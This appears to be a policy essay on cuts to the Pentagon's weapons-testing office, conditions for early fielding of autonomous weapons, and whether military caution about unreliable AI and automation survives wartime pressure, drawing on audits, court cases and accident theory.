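If troops receive a weapon before its operational testing is complete, the U.S. Code gives DOT&E access to operational records and data so that it can finish its work. This right applies whichever authority the Pentagon used, including for urgent purchases and prototypes left with units. But the defense secretary decides when and how DOT&E gets the data, consistent with operational security, and access could take months. The provision also does not require anyone to record the data, so DOT&E may have nothing to review if a drone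 sent back no video and left no wreckage.

Combat evidence has already affected DOT&E's decisions. In June 2025 the Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports that the bombs guided accurately and worked as intended, and that DOT&E therefore stopped overseeing the weapon. Alone, 14 successes rule out only failure rates above about 19 percent, though DOT&E could also consider earlier tests. People chose the points these bombs flew to, but testers of a weapon that picks its own targets would also need to know what it nearly attacked.

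In 10 of its 28 evaluations that year, DOT&E could not fully judge the system because early fielding and early tests had not produced enough data. It judged the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four effective, or 36 percent, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. The drop may be due to chance, since an underlying rate of 53 percent would still produce four or fewer effective systems out of 11 about one time in five.

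### The order of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo shrinking the Pentagon's weapons testing office. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel* reports that the office had 94 people before the cuts, 82 civilians and 12 military. In the memo, Hegseth limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, ordered contractor support to end within seven days and promised to save more than $300 million a year.

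Other accounts describe a much deeper cut. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) puts the cuts at about 74 percent of staff and nearly 80 percent of the budget. The figures are compatible because they count different things. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* starts from 118 civilians and a $377 million budget. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) uses 126 authorised civilian posts, some of which were probably vacant. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) adds 100 to 200 contractors.

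| What the figure counts | Before | After the order | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military staff | 94 | 45 | 52% |
| Civilian staff | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Civilians, as CBS News counted them | 118 | 30 | 75% |
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Staff and contractors together | 194 to 294 | 45 | 77% to 85% |
| Annual budget | $377 million | about $77 million | 80% |

The reported 74 percent almost certainly comes from the third row, where the exact figure is 74.6. The 80 percent figure depends on the Pentagon actually saving the $300 million. Even at $250,000 a year each, 88 civilian posts would cost $22 million, so nearly all the saving would have to come from contracts and other spending.

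The office had recovered a little by January 2026, to 45 civilian posts, but unevenly. Space and strategic warfare had fallen from 14 posts to three and was back to nine. Land warfare, which probably handles many of the Army's small drones, had fallen from 19 to four and had regained only one.

### Effects on oversight

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* gives a drop from 251 to 152, but counts only the programmes listed for operational testing. Most of the other 21 or so programmes on the 2025 list were probably there only for live-fire tests.

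Some removals were routine because the programme had finished its tests, merged with another or ended. Others are harder to defend. In July 2025, DOT&E dropped a chemical-weapons detector because its development had stabilised, although the programme had not finished retesting changes to its hardware and software. DOT&E also removed the Army's new infantry rifle, the XM7, from the list.

Shortening the list did not make up for the lost staff. GAO's breakdown by area adds up to 89 civilian posts before the order, fewer than the 126 authorised. Even counting from 89, the load rose from about three programmes per civilian post to nearly four, with much less help from contractors. Staff told the auditors they were covering subjects they did not know well, and Military Times mentions gaps in electronic warfare. In August 2025 the office had too few people to observe a cyber test of the Pentagon's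 own office software.

The loss of contractors also cut off DOT&E's staff from the Pentagon's central store of test data for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that supplied much of the office's technical expertise, managed the store and received notice in June 2025 to stop all its work for DOT&E.

GAO warned that weapons could now reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls, but it did not identify a case where this had happened. That is only weakly reassuring, because the audit ended about a year after the cuts and undocumented faults are hard to find.

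DOT&E's annual report mostly discusses autonomy as something the Pentagon is not yet equipped to test. The office asks for ranges where several uncrewed systems can operate together with allocated radio frequencies, realistic simulators that include a system's actual hardware and software, and staff who can analyse data from AI-enabled systems. The report has chapters on a few uncrewed aircraft, such as the Navy's MQ-25, but none on Replicator, the Drone Dominance Program or LUCAS. The office still oversees few middle-tier programmes, although Congress gave it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more.

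The public can now see less of this work because the office has pulled its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). In a letter of August 12, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross cited the GAO audit and asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and restore the reports (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They noted that the 2026 defence law directs the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job, and that another law requires an unclassified version of each annual report.

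The Pentagon said the removal was meant to strengthen operational security. But on August 17 POGO found the files still on the site, with no links to them, and posted its own copies. Only people with a military access card can now view the oversight list on the site, so an outsider has to ask whether a particular drone is on it.

### Was the office redundant?

The Pentagon argued that DOT&E duplicated work and slowed weapons deliveries. The services already run the tests and write the first evaluations, and a spokesman said the change would give them "greater trust". In November 2025 Hegseth said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", which is a reasonable aim when troops are dying for lack of a weapon.

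Some experienced outsiders partly agreed. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, called the office valuable but "burdensome" and thought scaling it back might make sense. A former senior defence official told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*) that the cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services had robust testing of their own. The official would have worried more if the order had changed the testing standards, which it did not.

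William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief buyer under President Biden, replied that service testers may lack the "clout" to get a fault fixed, whereas Congress and the press pay attention to DOT&E. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, predicted that it would "unquestionably fail". Another former official thought the cuts might even slow programmes down, which could happen if programmes had to wait for a smaller staff to review their plans.

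The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 support LaPlante's point about clout, since the Army had not fully corrected errors that its own tests revealed. But DOT&E had existed for 20 years by then, so having an independent test office did not guarantee that errors would be corrected either. Warren's 2025 letter overstates DOT&E's effect when it credits the office's discovery of faults in MRAP vehicles with saving more than 2,000 lives, because the Pentagon's similar estimate was for the vehicles as a whole.

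Robert Behler, who led the office in Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could manage its duties, especially the annual report. The office did produce one in March 2026, but the previous edition had appeared in January and was over 100 pages longer.

The argument from speed is still weak, because the Pentagon has not released the internal review behind the order or shown how many months DOT&E was adding to programmes. In the MRAP and Replicator programmes, much of the delay came from requests, budgets and factories. The Pentagon could also save time without removing the independent check. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers in programmes' acquisition strategies and testing in repeated short rounds. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, but according to the August letter it had carried out none of them.

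### Conditions for an early release

When an official decides to field an autonomous weapon before its tests are complete, DOT&E or a service's own testers can draft conditions for its use. The official then has to put them in the written decision, because the testers cannot impose them.

Several good conditions follow from *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), DOT&E's guidance on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It applies on every acquisition pathway. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because the test methods were not mature. It would cover a drone's target recogniser trained on labelled pictures, but not software that taught itself to manoeuvre in a simulator. DOT&E approves exceptions for systems on its oversight list, so testing of a weapon that is not on the list may depart from the manual without DOT&E's knowledge.

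An official deployed the hypothetical interceptor under urgent acquisition even though it sometimes chased the base's own quadcopters at dusk. Suppose the Army has ordered 600 of them.

The release should begin with a written statement of what nobody has tested. For this interceptor, it might list rain, fog, jamming, nearby helicopters and two interceptors in the air at once. It should list the fault at dusk separately, because testers have seen it happen. The manual already calls for a "model card", a short document on what an AI model can do and where it performs badly. The soldiers who launch the interceptor need this information as much as the official does.

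Each gap should lead to a limit on place, target or mode, unless the official explicitly accepts the risk. The interceptor could operate only within three kilometres of the base, away from the helicopter route, and attack only small, slow aircraft. At dusk it could switch to a semi-autonomous mode, in which a soldier confirms the target before the interceptor attacks. If a third of attacks come at dusk, and waiting for confirmation lets through a fifth of the drones that the interceptor would otherwise have stopped, the base loses about 7 percent of the interceptor's protection. If the interceptor were banned completely at dusk, the base would lose a third.

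The software should enforce these limits where possible, because soldiers under attack may forget an order. Testers then have to check the limits too. A boundary that depends on satellite navigation may fail under jamming, so testers need to know what the interceptor does when it can't determine its position.

A small first batch limits the damage from faults that nobody has found. Suppose one launch in 200 would end in an attack on a friendly aircraft. If the Army sends 40 interceptors to one base and launches them all, the chance of at least one such attack is 18 percent. If it launches all 600, the chance is 95 percent. Even 40 launches without a failure would not prove the weapon safe, because they rule out only failure rates above about 7 percent. A small batch also leaves other bases waiting, though it adds less delay if the factory needs months to build the rest anyway.

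The Army should record every launch, including those that a soldier called off. The interceptor destroys itself when it hits, so its video has to reach a ground station before impact, and a separate camera at the base could film the attack in case jamming cuts the link. The record should also give the software version, the weather and what the soldier did. The release could require the base to send the record and video to DOT&E within a week, so the office does not have to wait for the secretary to settle the timing. The Army's testers should review the material first, because DOT&E may not have anyone free.

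Updates need regression tests, and under the manual, test plans should specify them. The manual also requires testers to keep a set of test data that the developers never see. For the interceptor, this could be 2,000 video clips, including many of friendly quadcopters at dusk. A computer could test each new version on them overnight, before testers fly it in the cases where its performance is most likely to have changed. The developers may gradually learn what is in the set from their scores, so testers should keep adding clips from recent attacks. Units should keep the previous version ready to reload, since the manual calls for a way to return to it or to a safer mode.

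The release should also name someone with the authority to withdraw the interceptor. The base commander could suspend its use there immediately, while a named general outside the buying office decides for every base. They should agree on the triggers beforehand. If the interceptor attacks a friendly aircraft even once, autonomous use should stop everywhere that day and not resume until engineers find the cause. For ordinary misses, the trigger can be a number of failures. If the interceptor achieves the 90 percent success rate its manufacturer promises, six or more failures in the first 20 launches would happen only about 1 percent of the time, so that many should prompt a review. The ban on automatic pass marks applies to the decision to deploy, and does not appear to prevent an official from setting such triggers for withdrawal.

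The last condition is an expiry date, which neither an urgent finding nor a waiver of the senior review has by default. Ninety days would suit the interceptor. If expiry meant removing it from a base under attack, officials would almost certainly renew the release without reviewing the evidence. A better rule would keep the interceptor at the base after expiry but require a soldier's confirmation at all hours.

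Ninety days is also long enough to test a repair of the fault at dusk. Testers could remove the explosive charge and fly the interceptor five times an evening against practice drones, with friendly quadcopters nearby. After 12 evenings they could have 59 clean flights, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 20. After 60 evenings they could have 299, enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100. The engineers would have to leave the target recogniser unchanged throughout, and the testers would need varied weather. If bad weather limited them to 150 clean flights by day 90, they could rule out only failure rates above about 2 percent. The official could then allow another 30 days of autonomous use, but only by signing a new decision that included that figure.

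## Whether a culture of reliability survives the pressure

Written conditions on an early release do little good unless the people who apply them look for faults and act on what they find. That takes a culture of reliability, an organisation's habit of testing, reporting faults and withholding equipment until someone has shown it works. Some scholars think this habit makes the most dangerous uses of autonomous weapons unlikely even in war, because armed forces have their own reasons to distrust unpredictable machines. Others expect war, or a race with a rival, to weaken the habit.

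### The argument from military caution

The argument is a reply to the fear that automated systems on two sides could react to each other faster than leaders can follow, so that a false alarm or a mistaken shot grows into a war nobody chose. Speed could also push leaders into rash decisions. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who directed a Pentagon office on emerging capabilities, has warned of this too. NTI's *Risky Business* summarises his point that fighting at machine speed can bring a faster victory but also a quicker defeat.

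Yet Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also gives the main reason for reassurance, which is that "militaries want their systems to work". A weapon with serious safety flaws does not work well, and commanders like to keep control of their weapons, above all the most destructive ones. Modern militaries also test strictly, and doubts about whether testers can validate AI have already slowed its adoption in the United States. For this to protect anyone in wartime, four things have to be true:

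- Commanders suffer when a weapon misbehaves.
- They can tell that it is unreliable before they depend on it.
- They can refuse it, or persuade someone who can.
- Waiting for a better weapon costs them less than using a bad one.

Horowitz's claim is narrower than the argument people often build on it, because the article is about nuclear forces, where trust matters far more than it does for ordinary weapons. The article also allows exceptions for governments that fear losing their nuclear forces in a surprise attack and for autocrats who distrust their armies, since both have more reason to automate. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which by most accounts would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not answer. Perimeter shows how far a frightened government may go towards automation, although people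 would probably still have made the final decision to launch.

Horowitz also expects people to trust a new technology too much in their early enthusiasm, too little after it disappoints them, and then, with experience, as much as its performance warrants. Military caution offers the least protection during the early enthusiasm. Horowitz concedes that it is "hard to make a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about AI's effect on nuclear stability, because militaries have used AI so little in that area.

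### A captain, Ukraine's pilots and an AI company

The best-known example of caution under fire is a US warship captain's decision to postpone an AI-based software update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis. Steckler's account comes from a single anonymous interview and does not identify the ship or the software. The captain had a good reason to wait, since the crew knew the existing software and a fault in the new version could have appeared while missiles were on their way. But the same reasoning applies to almost any update during combat, so the case may show caution about change in general more than about AI.

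Steckler blames the delay on missing doctrine and training. If that is right, better training would have removed the captain's doubts whether or not the software deserved trust. Soldiers also refuse good equipment. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature, which probably hurt their army's performance. More recently, survey research found that soldiers calling for air support preferred a crewed aircraft to a drone with identical capabilities. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that someone has judged a weapon's reliability correctly. Nobody has also counted how many other captains installed similar updates without hesitation.

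Ukraine's continued demand for drone pilots is evidence on a much larger scale. Its commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but could make mistakes. Caution could explain the demand for pilots, but a simpler explanation is that nobody could yet supply autonomous drones that were good enough. It will be possible to tell which explanation is right only when such drones are cheap and plentiful, because if Ukraine still insists on pilots then, the reason will be caution.

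Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, explicitly cited reliability when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon used the models for work including intelligence analysis and operational planning, under contracts that did not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejected those terms on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writing that today's "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Amodei thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, so the refusal was not permanent. The company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make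 the systems more reliable, but according to Amodei the Pentagon had not accepted.

When a company turns down a customer because its own product is not good enough, the claim is somewhat credible because the company loses money by making it. But Amodei gave no failure rates, and he was writing about large general-purpose models, not the small vision programs that fit on a cheap drone. Anthropic is also a supplier, so its caution is weak evidence of what commanders would do.

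The Pentagon's response shows more about the pressure on people who raise doubts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post on the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a "significant supply chain risk" on March 3, and that three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Steckler reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed Pentagon contracts without the limits Anthropic had demanded, and faced criticism and resignations for doing so.

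The courts have so far disagreed about the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a California judge found that the label was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision, with a finding of "ample support" and one dissent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The rulings concern parallel designations, so neither reversed the other. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on October 13 (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Eight days later Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, reported that a bipartisan group of former officials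 had warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The court appears not to have answered by early December.

The dispute over Claude was about whether a supplier may restrict lawful military uses, and a defence ministry can reasonably want to make that decision itself. None of this shows that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in an autonomous weapon. Still, if the appeals ruling stands, other suppliers may hesitate to say in a Pentagon contract that their product is not ready for some use.

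### The people who suffer and the people who decide

Steckler writes that no commander would field equipment that put friendly forces at unacceptable risk, even in a major war. Several examples in the same paper cast doubt on this claim. In the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete and lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire. In the early 2000s, the US Army issued untested body armour. Marines in Vietnam had to rely on M16 rifles that jammed.

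These cases are consistent with the claim only because of the word "unacceptable". Commanders may have thought the risk from the B-29's engines acceptable for a bomber with its range, and people accept more risk in war. The examples also show that the people who suffer from a bad weapon are often not the people who chose it. B-29 crews did not approve the production schedule. Users' caution restrains an armed force only if their complaints reach someone who can act on them.

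A culture of reliability did not prevail in a US Army programme that Steckler knew first-hand as an aviation officer. From 2014 the Army paired its Apache attack helicopters with the RQ-7 Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone that took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war, as Horowitz would expect of people in danger. A company commander explained that they had "more reliable" aircraft to do the job. But the Army promoted officers who reported success and gave junior leaders few ways to report failure. It named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and kept the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

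The Shadow was an unarmed aid, so crews who doubted it could leave it in a hangar. A unit's private doubts about an air-defence network would have less effect on whether it used the network, because the whole theatre depends on it.

Commanders may also fail to notice that a system is unreliable, especially if it is nearly always right. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some people a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. Those people did worse than people without the aid. They missed events when the aid failed to point them out, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. Patriot crews made a similar mistake in 2003. This undermines the argument from caution, because commanders may stop checking a weapon once it is good enough to win their trust.

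A commander can also hand decisions over gradually, though the argument tends to picture a single moment of choice. Maven, an American system that helps staff find and process targets, is not an autonomous weapon, because people still approve the strikes. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets processed from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000. Checking 5,000 targets a day for ten minutes each would take 104 people on eight-hour shifts. Twenty people would have less than two minutes for each target. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces struck about 340 targets a day, which would have given 20 people 28 minutes for each. But a commander who used the full capacity without adding staff would give up most of the human check without ever deciding to.

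### Rivals, tight budgets and orders to hurry

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, argued in *Killer Apps* (2019) that the greatest danger in a race for military AI is that everyone rushes out unsafe systems. Each side might prefer that both test thoroughly, but neither can see how much testing the other does, and each fears that its rival will field a weapon first. A general who values reliability may then accept less of it to avoid falling behind. In a later article, Scharre denied that military spending on AI amounts to an arms race in the usual sense, but he still thought competition could lead militaries to cut corners on testing.

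Shortening a weapon's testing defeats its own purpose if the result is a drone that misses most of its targets, because a weapon that doesn't work gives no advantage. This is much less true of a drone that usually hits its targets but occasionally attacks a friendly vehicle, because an army could win battles with it for months before the fault appeared. Horowitz adds that competition is most dangerous in a middle period, when armies are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system but engineers have not solved its safety problems. Small drones that choose their own targets are probably in that period now.

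Pressure can also make an army overvalue a new weapon. In *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, an early version of an article published the next year as *Dangerous Changes*, Kuo (2021) studied why some innovations leave armies weaker. Kuo argues that a service whose commitments grow while its resources shrink is tempted to gamble on a new capability before anyone has good evidence that it works, and to cut older methods that do work to free resources for it.

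The main example is tank warfare. Between the world wars, Germany combined its tanks with infantry and artillery, while Britain built armoured brigades almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with hardly any support. The British then performed poorly in the North African desert in 1941 and 1942, and had to relearn older methods while fighting.

The political scientist Stephen Rosen looked for clear cases of bad innovation in the American military and found only failures to innovate. Kuo disputes this common view and thinks scholars have mostly studied the successes. Even if Kuo is right, the theory fits today's Pentagon only in part. American defence spending reached about $1 trillion in 2026, the highest on record, so resources are not shrinking overall. Kuo also leaves out wartime changes, because combat shows armies what works. The theory therefore applies better to a force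 preparing for a war over Taiwan than to one already fighting, as Ukraine is. Still, independent testing might be one of the older strengths the Pentagon is giving up for speed, since it has cut DOT&E heavily.

The most direct pressure comes from the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) sent to its senior leaders and commanders on January 9. In it, Hegseth tells them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. The strategy never defines the term, so the sentence could cover anything from a chatbot's tone to a weapon's choice of targets.

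The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and tells them to weigh risks "as if we were at war". It also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The directive on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, not a statute, but the strategy does not mention it, and it is unclear whether the board could waive parts of it. In a speech about the strategy, Hegseth said the department was "blowing up" such barriers, which it now treated as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

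Hegseth has a reasonable case. Much of the delay in American programmes comes from paperwork, and a force that waits years for software will fight with old software. The strategy also calls for constant field experiments and feedback within days, which could find common faults sooner than a slow test programme would. But officials must report how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and what it does for missions, and future funding depends mainly on the last two. Nobody has to report errors, near misses or how often operators overruled the software. An officer who delays a system to investigate a fault will therefore look worse on the measures of speed and no better on any other.

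The strategy also sets a goal of having the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. That goal is sensible for models that draft documents. If a weapon depended on such a model, testers who wanted 299 trials without a failure for each version would have to run about ten a day from the day of release to meet the deadline.

### Three theories of accidents

Sociologists have argued for decades about why organisations that handle dangerous technology have accidents. Their theories make different predictions about a military force in a hurry.

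Charles Perrow set out normal-accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow thought some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

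On this view, a single cheap drone is fairly safe, since a failure usually ends when the drone crashes. A network of radars, launchers and targeting software is much more dangerous. Haste adds to the danger by joining new systems before anyone understands how they interact, which testing each part separately would not reveal, and by removing pauses, such as a human confirmation, in which someone could notice a mistake. But the theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, which makes it hard to prove wrong and of limited use to an official choosing between two and four months of tests.

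Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley were more hopeful. They studied organisations that did complex, dangerous work with very few serious accidents, including American aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. Carrier crews train constantly, keep backups for people as well as equipment, and let even a junior sailor stop a landing that looks unsafe. People report their own mistakes because the organisation would rather know about them than punish them.

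If these researchers are right, a hurried force can stay safe as long as it keeps such habits. The US Navy's submarine service is an encouraging example. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy began SUBSAFE, a programme that requires written proof that the parts that keep water out are sound. From 1915 until SUBSAFE began, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The programme lasted through decades of competition with the Soviet Union. But submarine hulls change slowly, and crews have years to learn their jobs. A unit that gets new drone software every month, and new operators almost as often, would find these habits much harder to build.

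Diane Vaughan's theory of the normalisation of deviance describes how a good culture decays. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she traced how NASA and its contractor came to accept damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters. The design did not allow for the damage, but each time a shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers treated a little more of it as normal. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and seven astronauts died. On this theory, a force in a hurry abandons its standards without ever deciding to. After it grants one waiver for good reasons and nothing bad happens, it needs less reason to grant the next.

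Something similar happened to American destroyers and cruisers based in Japan, whose crews were short of time because commanders kept sending them on missions. GAO found that by June 2017 the crews had let 37 percent of their warfare certifications expire, more than five times the share two years earlier. That summer two of the destroyers collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. The Navy was not fighting a war at sea, so these habits can weaken even without one.

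In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons, Scott Sagan compared the hopeful and pessimistic theories and found the pessimistic one more convincing. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the Air Force hurried its first Minuteman missiles onto alert in Montana and worked around a safeguard that normally required a second control centre to take part in a launch. It did this even though the people in charge had every reason to be careful with such dangerous weapons. No accidental launch followed, which could be evidence of good habits or of good luck.

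### Frequent failures and rare ones

Much of this evidence fits together if war exposes frequent failures quickly and rare, severe ones late. A Ukrainian unit whose drones keep missing will change supplier within weeks, but a fault that has not yet appeared puts no such pressure on the supplier.

Suppose ten brigades each launch an autonomous drone 200 times a month, and the drone attacks a friendly vehicle in one launch out of 2,000. After three months and 600 launches, each brigade has a 74 percent chance of having seen no such attack. On average, about seven of the ten commanders would report in good faith that the drone was safe and conclude that skipping the tests did no harm, which is how Vaughan's slide begins. Yet there is a 95 percent chance that at least one such attack occurred across the ten brigades, which pooled reports could reveal.

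Even when failures are frequent and obvious, a unit can stop using a bad drone only if it has something else to use. The B-29's engines failed often, but crews kept flying it because they had no other bomber that could do the job. Frequent failures therefore get fixed fastest in cheap weapons from competing suppliers, and much more slowly in a single expensive system.

Many of the worst failures of autonomous weapons first harm people other than the commanders who rely on them, but the argument from caution assumes that the harm falls on those commanders.

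| Failure | When users would learn of it | Who suffers first |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap drone misses its target | The same day, if someone is watching | The unit that launched it |
| A cheap drone attacks the wrong target | Perhaps never, if nobody can visit the place | Civilians or a neighbouring unit |
| An air-defence battery lets a missile through | The same night | The people it defends |
| An air-defence battery fires at a friendly aircraft | Perhaps once or twice in a war | The aircrew |
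| An early-warning system reports an attack that is not happening | Within minutes, if an officer doubts it | Possibly both countries |
| An early-warning system misses a real attack | Only in a nuclear war | The country under attack |

Severe failures do provoke a reaction once they become known, but only after people have died. The restrictions on Patriot in 2003, for example, came within days of its failures. The reaction may also go too far. Horowitz warns that early accidents can turn a military against a whole technology, including the parts that work.

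### From cheap drones to air defence and early warning

An army that learns to field drones first and fix them later might carry the habit over to weapons whose failures are rare and severe. One reason to expect this is that officers who win promotion by moving fast with drones may later run air-defence programmes. Another is that the January strategy already applies the same measures of speed to very different projects, from office software to AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

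Strict and loose habits can exist side by side in the same military for a long time. The US Navy kept strict rules for submarine hulls while it let certifications lapse on its destroyers in Japan. Ukraine discards cheap drones freely but spent months preparing pilots for its F-16s. Soldiers seem able to distinguish expendable weapons from those that aren't. The distinction is least obvious when the same software runs on both. If a company's target recogniser does well on a $500 drone, an official may treat that record as evidence for using it in an air-defence battery, even though the drone's users would hardly have noticed the errors that matter most in air defence.

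People worry most about systems that warn of a nuclear attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a malfunction and reported it as one. An AI system might recognise real launches faster and give leaders more time to think. But its designers would have to train it on simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones. Years of correct reports could also make an officer in Petrov's position less willing to doubt it.

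Governments have been most careful with nuclear weapons, where the stakes are highest. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control those weapons. These promises are good evidence of strong caution, but they limit only who decides. A government could keep them fully while its officers came to trust the software completely.

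Nobody seems to have studied whether habits learned on drones spread to other weapons. A researcher could follow officers who move from drone programmes to air defence and compare the tests they waive with those waived by colleagues who did not make the move, but the Pentagon would have to release the waivers. There is also no public count of how often commanders refuse new AI systems, so the warship captain could be typical or a rare exception. Scharre's argument depends on how China and Russia test their systems, and very little is known about that. No army has yet used large numbers of weapons that choose their own targets through a long war, where rare faults would have time to show.
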